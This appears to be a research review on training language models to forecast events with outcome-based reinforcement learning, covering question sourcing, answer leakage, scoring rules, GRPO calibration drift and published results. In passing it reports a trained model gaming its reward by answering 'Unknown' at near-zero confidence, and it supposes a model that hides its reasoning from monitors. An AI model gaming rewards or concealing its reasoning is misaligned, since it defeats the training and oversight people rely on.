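# Training research judgment by rewarding predictions that later resolve

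## What would it mean to train research judgment on predictions?

Research judgment is skill at deciding which problems, methods and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. Many researchers call it "research taste", which the Alignment Forum's *Research Taste* page defines as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. One proposal for teaching language models this skill is to have them predict how research will turn out, then reward the predictions that came closest once the results are known. Developers already train models this way on questions about politics, economics and company news. It is much less clear whether the same training would produce research judgment, especially for research on keeping AI systems under control.

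Suppose a laboratory has twenty candidate experiments, four of which would give a useful result, but only enough compute (time on specialised chips) to run three. If it picks at random, it will miss all four about half the time. Good judgment would make that less likely, but the lab has to choose using only written plans, some earlier results and what its staff remember of similar attempts.

Being good at running experiments does not help much with choosing which ones to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) distinguishes implementation, which is writing code, debugging and running experiments, from taste, which is deciding which problems and experiments are worth the effort and what to conclude from the results. A lot of money depends on taste. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on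 research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that went to experiments that someone with better taste would have skipped.

Current models have some of this skill. Jaffe and Sherburn had models and human experts direct experiments on eight machine-learning problems, with the same coding agent implementing everyone's experiments, and compared how much compute each needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. But these problems gave quick feedback, so a researcher could see one experiment fail and try another within hours, while the lab with twenty candidates may wait months. *The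 Tasteful Agent* (2026) treats taste as "long-horizon judgment" because nobody can see which direction is better until the later work shows the difference.

### Where a reward could come from

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to improve a skill in a language model that can already write. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. An update then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so. This cycle repeats over thousands of prompts. The reward has to track what the developer wants, because it is the only guidance the model gets. A computer also has to be able to produce it very many times with little computation. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* offers the rule of thumb that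 the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. By that rule, research judgment should be among the harder skills to train.

For research work, developers usually get the number from one of three places. The most convenient is an automatic check, such as a unit test for code or a benchmark score for a trained model. Automatic checks can be used in more kinds of research than one might expect. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that improve scores on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But an automatic check needs a measurable target. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) observe that in open-ended research somebody has to choose a direction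 before any such target exists.

A judge can fill the gap by rating ideas, which is how people learn research judgment. In *Research Taste Exercises*, the AI researcher Chris Olah advises newcomers to have a mentor rate their ideas, since truly testing one often takes several months and the mentor is "a cheap proxy". But judges disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals and found that their first judgments agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Having the researchers discuss in pairs, and keeping only the judgments they felt strongly confident about, raised agreement to 68%. A model trained on the first-round scores would mostly have learned noise. Even when experts agree, they may be wrong, since those in a small field can easily share a mistake. Using a language model as the judge makes scoring less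 expensive, but the best model tested in *TASTE* matched the experts' preferences on only 60% of a carefully filtered set of pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts.

The remaining source is what happens later. An outcome reward is a training reward that a computer calculates from what actually happened, without using anyone's opinion of the answer. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had software write questions from news articles up to a certain date, and a second language model looked up the answers in later news. This gave them 5,620 questions without any human labels. The second model can make mistakes, but it reads reports that did not exist at the time of the forecast, while a model judge only rereads the information that the forecaster already had.

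Another reason to train on outcomes is that they can show when judges are wrong. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas that expert reviewers had already scored, some written by human experts and some by a language model. Each project took an average of 103 hours. Before the work began, reviewers preferred the language model's ideas, by 5.4 to 4.6 on a ten-point scale. Once reviewers could see the experiments, the language model's ideas fell to 3.4 and the human ones to 4.0. The larger drop for the language model's ideas is statistically significant, but with only 43 projects, the reversal in ranking is not. The second scores also came from reviewers, so they aren't a pure measure of outcomes. Still, a model trained on the first scores would have learned to prefer the ideas whose scores fell further after they were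 carried out.

Outcomes have drawbacks as a reward because they come late, they are noisy, and some measure the wrong thing. An event with a true probability of 80% fails to happen one time in five, and a forecaster who said 80% then gets a poor score for a good forecast. Trehan and Chopra object to citation counts and journal decisions because they take years to arrive and reflect the authors' visibility and the venue's prestige more than the quality of the research.

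### Questions that resolve

To use outcomes, a developer needs resolvable questions. Each has a fixed rule and a date by which something observable will settle, or resolve, its answer. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a question from a forecasting site about whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would achieve liftoff before 1 May 2023. The rule required the rocket to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before midnight Eastern time on 30 April. It did so on 20 April, and the question resolved to yes. Questions about research can take the same form. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) uses pairs of ideas, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its safety training), and the question is which will succeed more often on a set of benchmarks.

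The developer does not always have to wait for the answer. Every language model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing. If a question resolved after that date, the model still has to predict the answer, but the developer already knows it and can score the prediction immediately. This works only if the answer does not reach the model another way, such as through a misdated news article, a problem forecasting researchers call leakage.

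Forecasts are usually stated as probabilities, and one test of them is calibration, or how closely those probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. But in the lab above, where four of the twenty candidates would succeed, a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated by giving every candidate a 20% chance, which wouldn't help the lab choose which three to run. The training therefore needs a score that also rewards telling likely successes from likely failures.

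### From Autocast to outcome rewards

Work on forecasting with language models began with world events. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a set of 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments, with a news archive ordered by date so that a model could read only what had appeared before each forecast. Zou, Xiao and colleagues noted that models can train on the past as if it were still to come, an advantage over people, who can't practise predicting the collapse of the Soviet Union from the viewpoint of 1980 because they know how it ended. The models still did much worse than people. The best of the models tested answered 65% of true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 92% for the human crowd.

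Two years later Halawi and colleagues came much closer. Their system searched the news, reasoned about what it found and combined several forecasts into one. On 914 questions from after the models' knowledge cutoff, it reached a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd. The Brier score is an average squared error, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Part of the gain came from generating many forecasts on old questions and training the model to imitate the ones that had beaten the crowd. The team used outcomes to select these training examples, but not yet as a reward.

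In 2024, several groups announced systems that matched the best human forecasters, but the claims did not hold up. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that critics found too few test questions, events from before the knowledge cutoff, and search results that included pages published after the questions resolved. Any claim about training on outcomes has to be checked for the same three problems.

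*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the outcome itself as the reward. Methods that worked well for mathematics and code were fragile here, and could make a model extremely overconfident or cause it to produce gibberish. With some changes, training became stable, and a fairly small model became slightly more accurate than o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, though it remained less accurate than prediction-market prices. By April 2026, *FutureWorld* was running the whole cycle live, with about 2,000 new questions a day and rewards given as the events resolved.

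### Four claims

Nearly all of this concerns world events. Getting from there to research judgment, and to the research where people concerned about AI risk most want it, takes a chain of four claims:

1. Language models can learn to forecast better by training on outcomes.
2. The training also works when the questions are about research, such as which of two methods will score higher or whether a finding will replicate.
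3. A model that makes better forecasts about research also makes better choices about what to research.
4. The skill carries over to alignment questions that never resolve.

The third claim is plausible, but it still needs testing. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) distinguishes describing a component of AI training, implementing it, and anticipating what it will do to a training run. Researchers use the last of these to decide whether a change is worth trying. A model that could anticipate the effects of untried designs could rank its own proposals before using any compute to test them. But the experiment most likely to succeed is not always the one the lab would learn most from, and someone still has to come up with the candidates.

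The fourth claim depends on the distinction between capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems perform better at tasks, and alignment research, which aims to make them pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. The two overlap, and some alignment work has benchmarks as clear as any in machine learning, but much of it does not. Baig and colleagues note that research on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks of future AI systems, with no ground truth to check the work against. Good judgment would be very valuable here because there are far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues say of their own field in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

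Training on questions that resolve would then have to substitute for training on questions that do not. Joshua Clymer writes in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* that, more generally, developers must rely on models to generalise from tasks that are easy to grade to tasks that are hard to grade. In 2022, Zou and colleagues recommended forecasting questions because these "eventually become easy to evaluate", contrasting them with open problems in philosophy and science.

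If either of the first two claims fails, the method does not work for research, and little is lost. If the first three hold but the fourth fails, the method works only where results come back quickly and a computer can score them. Capabilities research fits that description better than alignment research does, so the training could speed up capabilities research, which alignment research is trying to keep pace with.

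## How is a language model trained on questions that later resolve?

To train a forecaster, a developer first collects a few thousand questions with known answers and, for each one, the evidence people had before the answer came out. The developer then runs the reinforcement learning cycle from the previous section on these questions, using the outcomes to set the reward. Training on questions about experiments instead of world events would involve the same steps and the same problems.

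### Writing and resolving the questions

Prediction markets are the easiest source of questions. On Polymarket, traders bet money on whether, say, Apple will launch an iPhone SE on 19 February, and the site records how each question resolved. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues took 10,000 Polymarket questions and picked a random forecast date for each from the time it was open. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that traders cared about but were still unsure of, so they required at least $5,000 of trading and a market price between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, which fell 7 to 90 days before resolution. This gave them 2,113 training questions. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks by asking each question on several dates, with different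 evidence available each time but the same outcome.

News articles can supply many more questions than markets. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had a language model read about 248,000 articles and write three questions on each, with background, a resolution rule and an answer copied from the article. One question asked who Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model checked the roughly 745,000 questions. It rejected 60% as invalid, mostly because the article did not clearly settle the question, and kept the best remaining question from each article. Over 40% of the questions it kept still contained the answer in their own text, so the second model rewrote those. Further filtering left 52,183 questions, 7% of the original number.

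Filtering the questions mattered more than the number of questions. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 filtered only to remove leaks.

A question writer that has read the answer can also give it away more subtly. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that newspapers mostly report things that happened, so the existence of a question written from news suggests that its answer is yes. On one set of such yes-or-no questions, even weak classifiers got more than 80% right. Other questions were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block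 in Detroit.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues avoided much of this by giving their question writer only articles from before the forecast date. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked up the answers without access to the forecasts, so its mistakes added noise but could not systematically favour the model being trained. The team discarded questions it could not resolve with high confidence.

That reduces the problem of ambiguous resolution but does not remove it. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automatic resolver, and note that Polymarket has resolved some questions wrongly or controversially. If 3% of resolutions are wrong, events that were certain to happen will be recorded as happening only 97% of the time, and the model will learn to avoid forecasts near 0 or 1 even when they are justified. Discarding the doubtful cases limits training to questions with clear-cut answers,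 which excludes many questions about research, such as whether a finding has really replicated.

### Keeping the answer away from the model

Post-cutoff questions, which resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, are safe only if the developer knows the cutoff date, and published cutoff dates are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It normally denied knowing about a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it gave the correct date, though it could have guessed the date from earlier reports of the planned meeting.

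A model's release date is a safer boundary, because the parameters normally do not change afterwards. Ye and colleagues trained only on events from after their base model's release. Chandak and colleagues applied this boundary only to their test. They trained their base model, Qwen3, on events from January 2024 up to its release in April 2025 and tested it on later events. Qwen3's developer gives no official cutoff, and the model gives inconsistent dates when asked, so some of the training answers may already have been in its original training data. Rewarding the model for recalling those answers would not teach it to forecast.

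The way a developer selects questions can also leak answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who finds this question in a set of resolved questions collected in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. Developers can prevent this by using only questions whose scheduled closing date has passed, because then either answer could have appeared in the set. According to Paleka and colleagues, at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset could only have resolved one way by the time they were collected.

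Training methods differ in how the model gets its evidence. Turtel and colleagues (2025) retrieved headlines from before each forecast date and put them in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites, which nobody can edit afterwards, and gave the model up to five passages from articles at least a month older than the resolution. Both methods fix the evidence before training begins, so the model learns to weigh evidence but not to find it. Ye and colleagues instead let the model search a dated news archive during each rollout (one complete attempt at a question), and Afifi and colleagues let it search the live web. The reward then also affects which searches the model makes. This is closer to what a researcher does, since choosing an experiment involves finding out what others have already tried.

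Live search is also the hardest to keep free of later information. Search engines can limit results by date, but pages are edited without their dates changing, and sidebars show current news. More subtly, later information can affect the ranking. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages on the Wuhan Institute of Virology came up prominently. The pages may have been old, but the engine ranked them using data from after the pandemic began.

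Afifi and colleagues use three filters on the web results that the model sees. The first blocks prediction-market sites, the second removes results and lines of text from after the forecast date, and the third uses a language model to check whether each remaining result reveals the outcome. Strict filtering also removes good evidence. In one rollout about whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, the filter rejected the first two pages that the model tried to open, and one of the model's searches returned only an article from August 2024. None of these filters corrects how the search engine ranks results. A developer would need an older search system for that, or a simple one that only matches words. Wikipedia is another option because it stores every past version of its pages. Levy (2026) gave some models a tool for reading those versions in *Reinforcement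 Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*.

Training can itself leak answers, since learning who won an election reveals a lot about who won the primaries. Turtel and colleagues (2025) therefore trained on the questions once, in date order, and warned that a second pass leads to severe overfitting because the model has already learned the outcomes. The evidence for both precautions is mixed. Chandak and colleagues saw no notable difference between date order and random order, and a public recipe, Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, makes two passes over 1,024 questions, although most of the improvement comes in the first. Paleka and colleagues note that date order also has a drawback. By the time the model reaches a question, it has learned about events up to shortly before it, so it only practises forecasting a short way ahead.

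### Scoring a forecast

Let q be the forecast probability and y the outcome, with y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is (q − y)², and the usual reward is its negative. To see what this reward encourages, suppose the event has a true probability p. The score is then (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

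The term p(1 − p) comes from the event's uncertainty, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term (p − q)² is zero only when the forecast q equals the true probability p. A forecaster therefore gets its best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes, which makes the score a strictly proper scoring rule. For an event with a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

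Some scores that look reasonable don't work this way. If the loss were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, then for an event with a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 would have an average loss of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 would have an average loss of only 0.30. Training would therefore teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

The same formula shows why unbalanced answers cause trouble. The forecaster from the previous section that gives all twenty experiments a 20% chance gets a Brier score of 0.16, far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A model in training can first learn to give every question the same low probability, and may not improve much after that. Afifi and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping questions on which the market was nearly certain. Other teams have added slightly altered questions that resolve the opposite way. But a model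 trained on balanced questions, where half of the experiments succeed, will be too optimistic in a lab where a fifth succeed, unless it learns the local rate from the evidence.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. *Future-as-Label* uses it but restricts forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst possible reward is about −6.9, compared with −1 under the Brier score. Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, reports in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* that the Brier score gave more stable training, possibly because it is bounded.

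Questions without fixed options need a different reward, because the model must produce an answer as well as a probability. Chandak and colleagues first used a version of the Brier score in which a correct answer with confidence q scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². On about 40% of questions, the trained model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence, which scores about zero but avoids any real penalty. Adding one point for every correct answer cut this to about 4% of questions. The extra point does not depend on the stated confidence, so for any given answer the model still does best by reporting its honest probability. Rewarding correct answers alone led to very poor calibration. A similar reward might suit research, where people must name a promising idea even though most ideas fail.

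Developers also have to choose a reward for when the model submits no forecast. Afifi and colleagues use one minus the Brier score as the reward and give 0.55 for no submission. A forecast of 50% always receives 0.75, so the model can always do better by submitting that than by not answering.

### Updating the model

Most of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Older methods train a second model, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect on each question. GRPO does without the critic, which is typically as large as the model in training, and takes its estimate from a group of answers to the same question, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. For forecasting, it works like this:

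1. The model answers the same question several times. The rollouts differ because the model picks each word partly at random. Turtel and colleagues use four per question, Afifi and colleagues eight, and the Thinking Machines recipe 32.
2. The scoring rule gives each rollout a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each one. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. The update makes the text of rollouts with positive advantages more probable and the text of those with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Limits on the size of the change keep the model from moving too far at once.

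Suppose four rollouts give forecasts of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and the event happens. The average reward is −0.2475, and the forecast of 0.9 gets the largest advantage. If the event had not happened, the average reward would have been −0.3975 and the order of the advantages would have been reversed.

| Forecast | Reward if yes | Advantage if yes | Reward if no | Advantage if no | Average advantage if yes has a 70% chance |
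|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.2375 | −0.81 | −0.4125 | +0.0425 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | +0.1575 | −0.49 | −0.0925 | +0.0825 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.0025 | −0.25 | +0.1475 | +0.0425 |
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.3925 | −0.04 | +0.3575 | −0.1675 |

If the true probability was 70%, the update after a yes rewarded overconfidence, but a single outcome can't reveal this. A forecast of 0.7 scores better than 0.9 only on average over many similar questions, including those that resolve to no. Its average lead is just 0.04, while the gap between the two scores changes by 0.40 depending on the outcome. On questions exactly like this one, it would take about 80 outcomes for that lead to stand out clearly from chance. The update also applies to the whole rollout, so poor reasoning that happened to end in a lucky number becomes more probable too.

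ReMax (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is another method that needs no critic in its original form. It compares the reward for each sampled answer with the reward for the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. If that answer is 0.7 and the event happens, its reward is −0.09, so a sampled forecast of 0.9 gets an advantage of +0.08 and a forecast of 0.2 gets −0.55. Turtel and colleagues (2025) describe a version that instead learns an estimate of the expected reward during training, which brings back something like a critic.

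### Why forecasts drift to 0 or 1

After subtracting the average, the original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that every question has a similar influence on the model. This division harms training on forecasts.

Suppose a large group of forecasts lies close to 0.7, the true probability. If the event happens, the rewards differ only slightly, because squared error changes more slowly the closer a forecast is to the outcome. If it doesn't happen, the rewards differ about 2.3 times as much. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives yes outcomes more weight in the update relative to no outcomes. Ye and colleagues derive the probability towards which the update moves the forecasts. They divide each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescale the results to sum to one. In this example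 the target is about 0.84 instead of 0.7. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target becomes about 0.93, and it keeps moving towards 1.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, saw the same thing in experiments. They made up 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of yes answers. With the division, the trained model gave the highest available probability in every category with a rate above 50% and the lowest in every category with a rate below 50%. They then trained a language model on results from real biology experiments to predict whether disturbing one gene would strongly affect a particular feature of the cell. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions was almost the same, 67% and 68%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy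 would have missed the problem.

Leaving out the division fixes this. In a 2025 paper by Turtel and colleagues, the model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, some of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but some answers began switching between English and Chinese mid-sentence or breaking off into nonsense. The team added penalties for foreign-language passages, gibberish and missing explanations, which made both failures less common in a larger training run.

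Lee and colleagues warn that training on outcomes for long enough can still produce extreme forecasts, and suggest stopping early or training partly on market prices. A price of 70% is a direct, if imperfect, estimate of the probability, while a single outcome is either 0 or 1. Their simulations suggest that prices are the better training target when there are few similar events, and outcomes when there are many. Training on prices would therefore be useful for research questions, which are often unlike one another, but few of them have a market.

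The five main projects made these choices:

| Project | Training questions | Evidence | Reward | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 from Polymarket; 100,000 more written by a model in some runs | Headlines fixed before training | Negative Brier score | GRPO with and without the division; ReMax |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 written by a model from earlier news | News from before the forecast date, fixed before training | Logarithmic score | GRPO without the division |
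| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000 from news; 2,000 from the forecasting site Metaculus | Up to five passages from stored articles | Brier score, plus a point for a correct open-ended answer | GRPO without the division |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | Live web search with leak filters | One minus the Brier score | GRPO |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 Polymarket events, most on several dates | Search in a dated news archive | Negative Brier score, minus penalties for invalid output | GRPO without the division |

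### How many questions it takes to see progress

The noise that slows down training also makes it hard to tell whether training has worked. A developer would normally give the old and new versions of the model the same test questions and average the differences between their Brier scores. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. With n questions, the standard error of the average is 0.2/√n. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, an average gain of 0.01 has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, which requires (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.01)² questions, or about 1,500.

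Even then, a model with a true gain of 0.01 would pass the test only about half the time, because the measured gain would fall below 0.01 by chance as often as above it. An 80% chance of passing requires replacing 1.96 with 2.8, which raises the number of questions to about 3,100.

The standard deviation of 0.2 is an assumption, but published results support it. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues found that their best system beat OpenAI's o1 by 0.011 on 1,265 test questions, a difference that was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. This implies a standard deviation between about 0.15 and 0.20. At 0.15, the required numbers of questions fall to about 860 and 1,800.

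Many test sets are smaller than this. Afifi and colleagues tested on 265 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 0.024 under the same assumption. Their model's lead of 0.002 over Claude Opus 4.5 could easily be due to chance. A lab with 200 resolved questions about its own experiments could reliably detect only improvements of about 0.04 or more.

These calculations also assume that the questions are independent, which they often are not. Paleka and colleagues cite the 2024 US presidential election, which affected the answers to many political and economic questions about 2025. A forecaster that guessed the winner by luck would have looked skilled on all of them. Research questions can be linked in a similar way. If a new model turns out to be unusually good at hiding its reasoning, for example, many questions about monitoring methods could resolve the same way. Linked questions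 provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, so a test needs more of them.

### Outcomes that take longer than the time since the cutoff

Developers can train on post-cutoff questions without waiting only if the outcomes are already known. Both the forecast date and the resolution must fall between the model's cutoff and the day the developer builds the training set. If the cutoff was a year ago, the set cannot include questions that take two years to resolve. In practice, the horizons are much shorter, with questions in *Future-as-Label* looking ahead from a few days to several weeks and those of Afifi and colleagues at most 90 days.

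Long-range questions that resolve early are a biased source of training data. If a question asks whether a method will become standard within three years, the answer after one year may already be yes but cannot yet be no, so a developer who collected the resolved questions would see only successes. Excluding all such questions avoids the bias but leaves the model with no practice at long-range forecasting.

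A short window can also make a model generalize poorly to other periods. Lee and colleagues point out that a model trained on economic indicators from a boom may do badly in a downturn. In machine learning, a model trained on one year's experiments could learn which methods were doing well that year but little about why. Usable questions also run out, because each new base model has a later cutoff, which makes older questions useless for training it.

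If a question is still open but the market price of the event has moved from 30% to 90% since the forecast date, Lee and colleagues suggest that a developer could use 90% as a provisional answer. A developer could also train an older model, because more questions have resolved since its earlier cutoff. But Lee and colleagues say that older models are less capable and lack recent knowledge that would help them forecast.

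Some researchers instead build new models with early cutoffs, mainly to test economic and financial predictions on past data. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces one model for each year from 2013 to 2024, each trained from scratch on text from before its cutoff. In principle, a developer could ask the 2013 model which machine-learning methods would be widely used by 2020 and score the answer immediately.

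These models are small, however. The *DatedGPT* models have 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion to over 100 billion for the models in the table above. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reaches 4 billion, and its models score within a few percentage points of leading open models of roughly similar size on standard benchmarks. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) trains such models to follow instructions and describes the resulting accuracy as "a conservative lower bound" on what is predictable without leakage.

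An early cutoff does not guarantee clean data either. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". The 2013 model has also never read about transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, which limits its use for research judgment. It could practise judging the research of its time, but whatever it learned would stay in a small and outdated model.

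Early-cutoff models are therefore more useful for testing the method than for producing a good research forecaster. A developer could train the 2013 model only on questions that resolved within three months, then test it on questions that took five or ten years. If its long-range forecasts improved, that would be some evidence that questions that resolve quickly can teach a skill that also works on those that resolve slowly.

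## How much has this training improved forecasts of world events?

All five main projects from the previous section ended with a model that forecast better than it had before training. Three of them measured the change with Brier scores:

| Project and model | Test questions | Before training | After training | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025: DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | o1: 0.202 |
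| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label*: Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| The same model | 500 written from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3-235B: 0.226 |
| Ye and colleagues: GLM-4.5-Air | 230 events, most on several dates | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |
| The same model | 343 from the FutureX benchmark | 0.612 | 0.528 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.497 |

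Scores are comparable only within a row. Ye and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2 and is meant for questions with several possible answers. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771 on their first test and 0.680 on their second. On the yes-or-no questions in the other rows, it would have scored 0.25.

### How large the gains are

In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, the gain of 0.025 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Polymarket prices scored 0.151 on the same questions, so the trained system closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. Some of that improvement may have come from combining seven forecasts per question in the final system, rather than from the training. A model trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199. The team also simulated buying one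 share on each question, on the side the model thought was underpriced. The trained system would have made $52, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster less accurate than the market can still make money if it is right often enough about which way the price is wrong.

*Future-as-Label* reports a much larger gain, 0.068 on the Metaculus questions, which is about three times the expected margin of error for 293 questions. Combining seven forecasts from the untrained model improved its score only to 0.239, so averaging out random variation can't explain the gain. But the untrained model was hardly better than always predicting 50%, partly because it was badly overconfident. Its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.22 on average, and training cut this to 0.10.

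About half of the gain seems to have come from better calibration. The Brier score includes a penalty for miscalibration, equal to the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the gap was about the same at every level of confidence, this penalty fell from 0.2175² to 0.1042², or from 0.047 to 0.011, which accounts for 0.036 of the 0.068 improvement. The rest came from getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, the skill that would help a lab choose among twenty experiments. In the 2025 study, where the original model was better calibrated, calibration accounts for only 0.004 of the 0.025 improvement by the same estimate. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the training can improve both skills.

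Chandak and colleagues tested their model, OpenForecaster-8B, on 302 questions from news outlets that they had not used in training. It had a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size, and gave the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, though less often than some other large models. It was also the most accurate model on 86 questions from FutureX. This is weaker evidence than the first test because, with so few questions, the accuracy of a model that is right half the time is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. The same training added 25 percentage points to the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an older model whose developer had not used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason.

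Afifi and colleagues report that their small model finished ahead of every frontier model they tested. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.256. As the previous section showed, that gap could easily be due to chance, and reliably detecting one that small would take about 78,000 questions. Both models also did slightly worse than a forecaster that always answered 50%. Market prices scored 0.189, so better forecasts were possible. Training still had clear benefits. The model submitted a forecast on nearly every question, up from 79%, and its calibration error fell by about a third. It also cost about one cent per question, compared with 24 cents for Claude Opus 4.5.

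Ye and colleagues report some of the most convincing results, because they trained only on events after their base model's release and calculated confidence intervals that account for repeated forecasts of the same event. On their first test, the 95% interval fell from 0.685–0.777 before training to 0.574–0.677 after. The trained model still did worse than the crowd, giving the actual outcome on average about 67% of the probability the crowd gave it, up from 48% before training.

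Ye and colleagues also trained a version on only one forecast date per event, which scored 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the version trained on several dates. Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts, improving the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. This is encouraging for research, where results often take months, although none of these questions took nearly that long to resolve.

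### Training, searching and stronger models

Besides training, developers can improve forecasts by using a stronger model or building a scaffold, which is software that guides a model through searching, reasoning and combining several forecasts. In its guest post for Thinking Machines, Mantic says that the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments so far has been an off-the-shelf model with software that gathers evidence for it. To Mantic's knowledge, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast.

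Finding evidence helps even without any training. When Chandak and colleagues gave various models passages from their stored news articles, accuracy rose by 9–18%.

Ye and colleagues compared several approaches on the same base model:

| Approach | First test | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air with search tools | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| With a scaffold called BLF and no training | 0.671 | 0.592 |
| Trained with Chandak and colleagues' method | 0.765 | 0.583 |
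| Trained with Ye and colleagues' method | 0.626 | 0.528 |

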